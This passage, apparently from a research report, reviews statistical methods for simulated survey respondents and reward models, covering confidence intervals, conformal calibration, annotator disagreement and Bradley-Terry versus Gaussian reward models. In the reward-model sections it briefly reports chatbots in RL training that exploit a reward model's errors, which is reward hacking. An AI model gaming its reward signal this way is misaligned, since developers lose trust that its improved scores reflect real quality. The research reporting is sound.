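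Changing the temperature adjusts the spread more directly. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, much like the sharpening that Bang and colleagues applied to simulated people's answers. At T = 2, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 50%. Meister and colleagues used this method to reduce the distance for GPT-4's token probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273. Part of that improvement comes from the reward for a flatter guess, but the result is also lower than the 0.363 for a completely flat guess.

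Neither adjusting the temperature nor blending token probabilities with stated percentages can separate disagreement from ignorance. If the prediction is 50% on the split, unanimous and unknown questions, it stays 50% at every temperature. If the token probabilities and the stated percentages are both 50%, any blend of them is also 50%.

A large gap between the two methods might be a sign that a prediction is unreliable, but blending them hides the gap. Liu and colleagues report how often the top answers differ, but not whether predictions are less accurate on those questions. Anyone with the survey data could check this.

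### Consistent answers and measured errors

Asking a model for its percentages again doesn't reveal ignorance either. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) described travellers to nine open models and asked how likely each was to fly to each of 300 US airports, repeating each request up to 20 times. The five most likely destinations were fairly stable within a model, with an average overlap of 0.72 between repeats on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overlap between Llama models of different sizes was only 0.08 to 0.12.

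At least some of these models must be badly wrong, yet each would look reliable to a developer who only asked it the same question repeatedly. Huang and colleagues did not compare the predictions with real travellers' choices. They argue that no such data exist for hypothetical or future populations, so the relevant question is whether a model's predictions are consistent. But a model that always gave every airport the same probability would be perfectly consistent. Comparing several models is more informative because large differences show that some are wrong, although agreement could come from a shared mistake.

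Gong and colleagues had human answers, so they could estimate a simulator's errors separately from the spread of its predictions. They trained a statistical model to predict how far GPT-4o-mini's stated percentages would be from the truth, using only the question's text, the demographic group and the style of prompt. On questions left out of the training, the model explained 53% of the variation in the error. For role-played answers, the same approach did worse than always assuming the average error.

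Such an estimate could help a developer decide which questions to ask real people, but it gives only the expected size of the error. To put a confidence interval around a simulated result, the developer also needs to know how much the errors vary.

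## Confidence intervals around a simulated survey result

Pollsters usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it includes the true share in 95% of surveys. The standard formula for a yes/no question is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of respondents who approve and n is the number of respondents. The formula allows only for sampling error. It works just as well on simulated answers, but the interval then describes the simulator's answers, which may differ from the public's.

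### More simulated answers, same error

Suppose 50% of people approve of something and simulated respondents approve 60% of the time.

| Simulated answers | Interval if exactly 60% approve | Chance that the interval includes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% ± 30.4 points | 82% |
| 50 | 60% ± 13.6 points | 66% |
| 100 | 60% ± 9.6 points | 46% |
| 1,000 | 60% ± 3.0 points | almost 0 |

With 50 answers, the interval runs from 46.4% to 73.6% and includes the true share. With 100, it starts at 50.4%, just above the true share, and with 1,000 it starts 7 points above it. The last column accounts for the simulated share varying around 60%. A survey of 1,000 real people would give an interval about as wide as the one from 1,000 simulated answers, but it would include the true share 95% of the time.

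The extra answers reduce sampling error but not the error caused by information the simulator lacks, which here is a 10-point bias. As with simulated juries, all the simulated people share this error, so it doesn't average out.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a simulation by the survey firm Verasight. The firm took demographic profiles from US census data, used about 15,000 of its own interviews to assign each profile a party and a past vote, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how each simulated person would answer 16 questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulated ones fall short.

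The firm's benchmark was its own panel, so any bias in that panel would count against the simulation. The firm estimated that more than half of the error came from assigning people's political attitudes and the rest from the language model. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China found the same pattern in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, which tested eleven models on four tasks. Accuracy levelled off at around 50 to 100 simulated people.

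### Choosing how many answers to simulate

If too many simulated answers make an interval too narrow, a developer can look for a number of answers that keeps it wide enough. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) look for this number in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* using calibration questions, which resemble the new question but already have answers from real people.

For each calibration question, the developer simulates many answers and calculates an interval from the first answer alone, then from the first two, the first three and so on. For each number of answers, k, they count the calibration questions whose human result falls outside the interval. They choose the largest k for which the share of misses stays under a limit at k and at every smaller number. They then simulate k answers to the new question and report the interval calculated from them. If intervals from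 a single answer already miss too often, they set k to zero and the reported interval runs from 0% to 100%.

For 95% intervals, the limit on observed misses is 2.5% of questions instead of 5%, because the human results are themselves samples. If an interval lies entirely above the true share, the human sample will also come out above the true share about half the time, and it may then land inside the interval and hide the miss. The developer might therefore see only half of the real misses.

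The table above also shows that when the simulator is biased, an ordinary interval includes the truth less than 95% of the time, even with ten answers. Huang, Wu and Wang therefore widen all their intervals by a fixed factor. In their experiments, they in effect counted every two simulated answers as one.

The method works whatever the quality of the simulator, but it assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are random draws from the same pool. Under that assumption, the probability that the interval includes the truth is at least about 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of calibration questions. With 231 calibration questions, that minimum is 86%.

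An expanded version of the paper, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025, revised in 2026), tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3. One dataset had 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, each with five ordered answers that Huang, Wu and Wang scored from −1 to 1. The other had 412 maths questions that pupils aged 11 to 14 had answered online. Each simulated respondent had the profile of a real one. The researchers calibrated on a random 60% of the questions and tested on the rest, using 100 such splits. The share of misses was close to the target or below it for every model on both datasets.

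### The simulator's worth in human respondents

Huang, Wu and Wang also interpret the chosen number of simulated answers as a measure of the simulator's quality. If a language model were a call centre staffed by 50 people drawn at random from the population, with one of them answering each query, a million calls would reveal exactly what those 50 people think but would give no more information about the public than a survey of 50 people. The chosen number, divided by two to undo the widening, estimates the size of this imaginary staff.

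On the opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth the most, at about 58 people. On the maths questions, every model was worth about 20 pupils or fewer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The headcounts also look high. The ordinary formula gives an interval of zero width if every simulated answer is the same, so the experiments used one that adds a safety margin that doesn't depend on how much the answers vary. With 116 simulated opinions (twice 58), this margin alone is 0.36 either way on the scale from −1 to 1, while the ordinary interval from 58 real people would be at most 0.26 either way. With 40 simulated maths answers, the margin is 52 percentage points either way, so a teacher would learn almost nothing from the interval.

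The argument for interpreting the chosen number as a count of people also applies only to yes/no questions, but the opinion scores have five levels. So the numbers are more useful for comparing simulators than for deciding how many interviews to replace with simulation.

### Intervals that models state themselves

A developer can also ask a model to estimate its own uncertainty by giving an interval. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about population statistics on personality traits, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models answered each question with an estimate and a 95% interval.

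These intervals included the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models reasoned for longer, their intervals widened but did not include the true value significantly more often overall.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which widens them according to the errors seen on held-out questions. They held out 30% of the questions for each combination of model, reasoning setting and dataset. They scored each held-out question by dividing the estimate's error by the width of the stated interval. If the estimate is 30%, the stated interval is 25% to 35%, and the true value is 45%, the error is 15 points, the width is 10 points and the score is 1.5.

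They then took a score high enough to cover about 95% of the held-out questions. With 30 held-out questions, that is the largest score. If it is 1.5, each new interval extends 1.5 times the model's stated width on either side of the estimate, which makes it three times as wide as the original. After this correction, coverage came close to 95% for most combinations.

Conformal prediction made the intervals wide enough to include the true values but left them centred on the same low estimates. On percentages from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

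The method also treats the recorded human value as the truth. This is reasonable for statistics based on hundreds of responses, but a panel of 50 would add its own sampling error to the scores. Huang, Wu and Wang's approach is better suited to small panels because its limit on misses allows for that error.

### Trust, correct or walk away

Some simulations are too poor for a confidence interval to be useful. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) propose a way for companies to decide whether to trust a panel of simulated consumers, correct its results or reject it. They distinguish between simulating the wrong mix of people and simulating the wrong answers. If a panel has too many young city dwellers, a company can give them less weight. But if the simulated city dwellers are keener to buy than real ones, reweighting won't fix the error.

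| Decision | Human data needed |
|---|---|
| Walk away | Sometimes no human answers, since customers' demographics or a comparison between models may be enough |
| Trust | Real people's answers to the target question, covering every subgroup that matters |
| Correct | The same evidence, plus a record of everyone invited to the survey, including their traits, their simulated answer and whether they responded |

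A company should run the cheapest tests first. It should not use the simulated panel if matching the panel to its customers would leave less than 1% of the panel's effective sample size, or if different language models rank the customer groups very differently.

However, agreement between models is not enough reason to trust their estimates. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-40B all ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans correctly by warmth towards the Democratic Party. But on a scale from 0 to 100, they put Democrats' average rating of the party at 90, 84 and 55 respectively, while the real average was 73.

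Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, suggest other early checks, such as whether a model's answer for the average person falls between its answers for men and for women. A simulator could pass that check and still be 10 points too high for everyone. None of the models they tested, which are now old, passed all of the checks.

The main test for trust can also miss a constant error. Tigre and Souto calculate how much real answers rise, on average, when simulated answers rise by one point. They accept values of this slope between 0.5 and 1.5 in each subgroup. If a simulator overstated everyone's rating by 10 points, the slope would still be a perfect 1. A company should therefore also compare the average simulated rating with the average real one.

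The rules for the slope are also inconsistent. In the paper's worked example, a slope of 0.48 leads to "walk away", but in its results for high-income shoppers, slopes of 0.21 to 0.28 lead to "correct". Tigre and Souto say that their thresholds are defaults and that they can't give a minimum number of human respondents.

To correct a result, the company first predicts an answer for everyone it invited, using their traits and simulated answers. For each person who responded, it then adds the difference between the real and predicted answers, divided by that person's estimated probability of responding, so someone with a 20% chance of responding stands in for five people. The corrected result is the average of the resulting values across everyone invited. It is accurate on average if either the predictions or the response probabilities are right. However, in simulations with wrong response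 probabilities, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

The correction fails if people's willingness to respond depends on their answer in ways the company's records can't explain. Tigre and Souto tested this by hiding some of the real answers in an American election survey. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded information, the average error in ratings of the two parties was at most 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. When it depended on the rating itself, the error was 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the intervals included the true value less than 1% of the time.

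### Which questions the simulator gets wrong

The guarantees for calibrated and conformal intervals, like those from paired answers, hold only on average over questions. Suppose a simulator predicts 50% on each of 100 calibration questions, 98 of them split questions and two unanimous. Intervals of a few points either way would miss the truth only on the two unanimous questions, and this 2% miss rate is below Huang, Wu and Wang's limit. A developer who then asked about an unfamiliar slang word would get the same narrow interval as for a question that pollsters have asked for years.

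Unevenly distributed errors can also make intervals far too wide. Suppose one simulator is always off by 10 points, while another is exactly right on 90% of questions and off by 30 points on the rest. The second has the smaller average error, 3 points compared with 10. But because the developer can't tell which questions it gets wrong, its intervals must extend 30 points either way to cover the truth on 95% of questions, about as far as an ordinary interval from a survey of 11 people. The first simulator's intervals need to extend only 10 points either way, comparable to a survey of 96 people.

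A simulator's actual errors also vary across questions and groups. Verasight's simulation was off by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for and 2.1 on approval of Donald Trump, close to the error of a real poll of 1,000 people. It was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about a US military strike in Venezuela that happened after the model was trained. Errors also cancelled out between groups. The average error was 6.6 points for the whole population but 13.8 for Democrats, so an interval calibrated on national results would be too narrow for Democrats. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that giving models a demographic profile changed their accuracy little on most questions but badly distorted their answers to a few.

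*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates the whole distribution of a simulator's errors across questions, including the size of the worst ones. A developer could use this estimate to learn that a simulator with a small average error sometimes fails badly, but not to predict which question it will fail on next.

Calibrating each topic separately would help, but it requires many questions on each. With only 20 questions on a topic, Huang, Wu and Wang's guaranteed minimum falls from 86% to 63%. They pooled all the topics in the Pew data because even the largest had fewer than 200 questions.

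Calibration questions may also be unusually easy for the simulator, because they have already been put to the public and the results may be in the model's training data. A simulator that is as informative as 58 people on old Pew questions could be equivalent to far fewer on a practice that no survey has asked about. The developer can reduce this problem by asking real people some new questions and including those questions in the calibration set.

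Conformal prediction can vary the interval's width from question to question if the developer can estimate the likely error on each. Hobor and colleagues used the model's own interval width as the estimate. A developer could also use the statistical model that Gong and colleagues trained to predict a simulator's error, or Lail's automated judge, which estimates its ignorance on each item. The 95% coverage would still hold only on average, but if the error estimates were good, the widest intervals would mostly be on the questions that the developer should put to real people.

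## Reward models trained on preferences that divide people

A confidence interval helps a developer who looks at a simulated result before acting on it, but nobody looks at a prediction that goes straight into training another model. A reward model is a simulator whose predictions are used this way. It predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

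### Scores from comparisons

Annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If a share p of people prefer A, the score difference that predicts this exactly is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

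*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences. The difference between A's score and B's is 1.39 when 80% of people prefer A, 0.41 when 60% do and zero when people are evenly divided. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

The model assumes that how much a person likes a response is the response's score plus random noise, and that the noise is equally large for every response. It therefore gives equal scores to two responses that everyone finds equally good, and also to two responses that half the public loves and the other half hates. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together.

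Suppose the split, unanimous and unknown questions each ask which of two responses is better, and θ is the share who prefer A. The prediction is 50% each time, so the score difference is zero each time. One vote for A should then have very different effects:

| Question | Score difference before the vote | Correct prediction after one vote for A | Score difference after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
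| Split | 0 | 50.05% | 0.002 |
| Unanimous | 0 | 100% | Infinite |
| Unknown | 0 | 66.7% | 0.69 |

Bradley-Terry training can't reproduce this because the slope of its loss depends only on the vote and the current difference in reward. One vote for A therefore pushes that difference up equally hard on all three questions.

With many votes, the three questions do produce different results. On the split question, votes for A and B cancel out, so the difference between their scores stays near zero. On the unanimous question, every vote moves the difference in the same direction, and it keeps growing as long as training continues. On the unknown question, the votes determine where it settles. But a score difference, like a soft label, doesn't show how many votes support it, and on an unfamiliar pair of responses the model may strongly prefer one without any relevant evidence.

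### What a zero difference does to the chatbot

RLHF rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the result for two possible responses. Training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A rather than B by

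(p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model gives each response half the time, 80% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives A 99.9999% of the time.

When p is 50%, the multiplier is 1 and the chatbot doesn't change. That may be acceptable on the split question. On the unanimous question, a chatbot that gives each response half the time will keep doing so, even though everybody rejects one of the responses and a single human answer would have corrected the chatbot.

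Leaving the chatbot unchanged also favors whichever response it already gives more often. If the reference model gives A 99% of the time, a tie in reward keeps it at 99%. In the extreme case, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls "preference collapse", no finite reward can make the chatbot give a response that the reference model never gives, however many people prefer it.

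The same formula magnifies sampling error. If a panel of 50 people drawn from an evenly divided population happens to favour A by 58% to 42%, a chatbot that began at even odds will give A 96% of the time at a β of 0.1.

### Why annotators disagree

Public preference datasets used to have one annotator per comparison or publish only a combined label, which made disagreement hard to study. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual annotations for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four people who could rate one response slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between a pair's scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

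They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of causes from samples of these pairs. A pair can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
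|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

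For example, one prompt asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the annotators liked different poems. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or how to interpret an underspecified prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than careless labelling. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the three researchers who assigned causes agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

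Four votes are also weak evidence about any one pair. If the public is evenly divided and nobody declares a tie, all four annotators will still choose the same response one time in eight.

Preference labels also depend on who the annotators are. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, so a reward model could predict crowdworkers' choices perfectly and still be wrong about some of the experts' choices.

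### Equally sure when people disagree

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' predictions reflect disagreement among annotators. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, either on the majority label for each pair or on every annotator's label separately. For the Bradley-Terry models, they measured the probability assigned to the response the model scored higher. On HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 scores directly, and measured the gap between the two predicted scores.

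These are the average results in the 2024 preprint. The published version has different numbers for regression on majority labels.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref: pairs | Majority | All labels | HelpSteer2: pairs | Majority | All labels | Regression, majority | Regression, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
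| Agreed tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| Diverging, strong views on both sides | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 | 69 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| All | 500 | 0.762 | 0.647 | 576 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.565 |

On MultiPref, the majority-trained model was slightly more confident when annotators diverged than when they agreed. Training on all the labels lowered confidence everywhere, but by about as much on agreed preferences as on diverging ones. On HelpSteer2, the Bradley-Terry models were only three or four points less confident on diverging pairs. Every model predicted smaller preferences when annotators agreed on a tie, so the models could partly detect responses that people find equally good, but not responses that people feel strongly about in opposite directions.

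Zhang and colleagues describe this as picking a side. The models trained on all labels may instead be averaging over pairs they can't distinguish.

 

The model trained on all of MultiPref's labels was 64.7% confident on average and matched individual annotators' choices 64.8% of the time, so its confidence was about right overall. The model trained on majority labels was 76.2% confident but matched their choices 66.3% of the time. A confidence of 66% is too low for pairs on which people agree, but plausible for pairs on which two or three of four annotators prefer the same response. If a model can't distinguish these two kinds of pairs, its best prediction for both is a probability in between. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be a failure to identify where people disagree.

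The extra confidence of the majority-trained model is what the arithmetic predicts. Suppose a model sees many similar pairs on which the same share of people prefer A, and each pair's label is the majority vote of a small panel:

| Share who prefer A | Score difference from all votes | From majorities of three | From majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
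| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 2.79 |

With majority labels, the score difference depends on the size of the panel as well as on public opinion. Soft labels avoid this, and on average they give the same training target as training on each vote separately. The two methods can still perform differently when each item has only a few votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) reports better results on the CIFAR-10H images from feeding in the votes one at a time.

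### Finding the divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether developers could find divisive pairs by looking for small score differences. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agree. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, whichever labels they were trained on.

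Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better. One outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and it scored 0.615 on MultiPref. Another, trained on HelpSteer2, predicts the share of annotators who will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if the product of the predicted shares of 1s and 5s is high, and it scored 0.648. Each scored about 0.16 higher than a Bradley-Terry model on the same dataset, but the higher-scoring one still gets the order wrong 35% of the time.

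The second method also can't fully separate disagreement among annotators from the model's uncertainty. If half of the annotators are certain to score a response 1 and the other half 5, the product is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the model predicts that everyone will give the same score, with 1 and 5 equally likely.

The language models that developers use as automated judges to compare responses were similarly decisive. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner on 73.8% of pairs with diverging preferences and 73.1% of pairs with agreed preferences. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

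The judge can penalize a developer for handling divisive prompts carefully, such as by refusing whenever some users would think it unsafe to comply. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. On underspecified prompts, it gave responses that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user what they meant.

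Zhang and colleagues also used their five-score model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred complying every time. Responses that asked a clarifying question lost in five of six cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability or scoring them separately.

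### The case for majority labels

A chatbot needs a default response when a user asks for a crude joke about a politician, and a developer may reasonably want that default to follow the majority. Training on all the votes doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to each of the others, but B wins more comparisons overall because it wins 40% of those with A and all of those with C.

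Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Bradley-Terry training produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up these wins. With equal numbers of comparisons, B therefore gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

Majority labels would put A first. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that training a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, on majority labels recovers the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the model can represent it. Still, there is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. The choice between majority and soft labels therefore determines which response wins here, and *AI of the People, by the People,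 for the People* treats that choice as a question of how to make collective decisions.

Neither kind of training guarantees that a response everybody prefers will get the higher score. Ge and colleagues proved this for linear reward models, and Hollender and Kraiczy found that all-vote training can still fail with more flexible ones, including small neural networks. Disputed comparisons keep the scores close together, and within that limited range the model may fit common comparisons but get a rare unanimous one wrong. The examples are constructed, so they don't show how often this failure happens in practice.

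Majority labels are easier to justify when disagreement comes from mistakes. Slocum and colleagues want chatbots to represent minority views, but they concede that favouring the majority can filter out random error. They trained on a dataset in which annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite evidence that much of this was noise. That argument is weaker for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where mistakes in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disagreements.

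Direct comparisons give mixed results. When Fang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, majority labels raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% on the RewardBench benchmark but lowered it from 59.3% to 57.1% on another, PPE-P. On PPE-P, its average squared error in predicting choices rose from 0.236 to 0.295, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. The majority-trained model was also worse for training a chatbot, which soon learned to exploit the model's errors. The quality of the chatbot's responses fell, as measured by a stronger reward model.

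### Following a majority that nobody has counted

Choosing majority rule doesn't tell a developer which side has the majority, and a small panel can easily get it wrong.

The cost of not knowing depends on why the prediction is 50%. Suppose a developer has to choose between A and B on each of the three example questions. Choosing now will satisfy half of the population on average. The developer could instead find out the true share first and follow the majority:

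| Question | Expected share satisfied by choosing now | After learning the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 50% | 51% |
| Unknown | 50% | 75% |
| Unanimous | 50% | 100% |

A developer who picks a side on the split question makes a defensible decision, knowing that about half of the public will dislike it. But treating the zero difference on the unanimous question as a tie risks choosing a response that everybody rejects. A believer in majority rule therefore has a strong reason to distinguish ignorance from an even split.

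The same mistake can affect the choice of training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from RLHF or handling them specially, so that the chatbot doesn't learn only one side's view. But if the method for finding them also flags pairs the model knows little about, the developer will throw out the slang-word question, which one more vote would have settled.

MultiPref already has enough votes for a developer to run Johnson and colleagues' paired-answer check on a reward model. The developer should run the check separately for predictions near 50%, and should also separate crowdworkers' votes from experts' votes, because combining those votes would hide the differences that Jha found.

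## Reward models that report a spread as well as a score

A Gaussian reward model gives each response two numbers, where a Bradley-Terry model gives one score. It predicts that people's opinions of the response follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s (the "spread"). Louis Thurstone proposed this kind of model in 1927.

### A bell curve for each response

The probability that a randomly drawn person prefers A to B is

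P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula assumes that a person's opinion of A is independent of their opinion of B.

Suppose a bland response and a divisive one both have a mean of 0, but the bland one has a spread of 0.5 and the divisive one has a spread of 3. People choosing between them will split evenly, so we can't infer either spread from that comparison. But when each is compared with a poor response that has a mean of −2 and a spread of 0.5, 99.8% of people will prefer the bland response and only 74% will prefer the divisive one. Comparisons with other responses therefore contain some information about how divisive a response is.

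The model still turns its means and spreads into one predicted share for each pair, with no indication of how far off that share might be.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use such models to detect what they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

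Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users and seriously harms the few who need the money. The researchers prove that when there is hidden context, no method can, in general, use comparisons alone to rank responses by average benefit. A comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

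Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each response. It has two versions, Gaussian and categorical. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent opinions that cluster at two extremes.

They tested both on a dataset with deliberately hidden context. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the less harmful one, and the reward model wasn't given the instruction they had followed. To measure the effect, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between the responses' means. In the Gaussian version, this share was 89% with only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data and 53% with both. The corresponding shares in the categorical version were 63%, 53% and 41%.

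Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not try to model uncertainty from limited data. In this report's terms, the spread measures disagreement, because it would remain even with unlimited data wherever hidden context affects people's choices.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Multiplying every mean and every spread by 10 makes the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula both grow tenfold, so the predicted preferences stay the same. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change them either. Fang and colleagues use these two facts to prove that pairwise preferences cannot determine the means and spreads, however many comparisons the developer collects.

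The problem is somewhat worse than they describe, because they consider one constant applied to all prompts. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so a different constant for each prompt would also leave every prediction unchanged. A spread of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first prompt divides people more. Any information about the relative size of the two spreads comes from the network's tendency to treat similar prompts alike.

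Multiplying every mean and spread by 10 leaves the ranking of responses the same if the developer scores each response by its mean minus its spread. But it would change the results of a rule such as "ask people whenever the spread exceeds 2". It would also change the chatbot's training, because rewards ten times as large would overwhelm an unchanged penalty for moving away from the reference model.

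### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding judgments of single responses. Each response gets two labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve with those shares below them. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

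Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1:

| Response | Above the low threshold | Above the high threshold | z₁ | z₂ | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 / 1 = 2 | −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Bland | 98% | 2% | 2 | −2 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 |

People would split evenly between these two responses, but the thresholds give the responses different spreads. The thresholds also rule out the tenfold scaling, because with a spread of 20, only 52% of people would put the divisive response above the low threshold, instead of 69%.

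Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest reward model, which has 1 billion parameters, on the RewardBench benchmark. The last three columns differ in which model supplied the threshold labels.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | Skywork labels | DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels | DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
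| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The thresholds helped in nearly every case, but much less on PPE-P, where the version with Skywork labels beat the plain Gaussian by at most 2.2 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian scored 88.2% on RewardBench, and the three threshold versions scored between 87.6% and 88.8%. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot soon began to exploit the plain Gaussian's errors, while the threshold versions remained stable.

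It isn't clear that better estimates of disagreement caused these improvements. The labels came from models that were already good at judging responses. Skywork, an existing reward model, scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. The new reward models may have learned from these labels which responses are better. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same extra labels would have tested this, but the comparison didn't include one.

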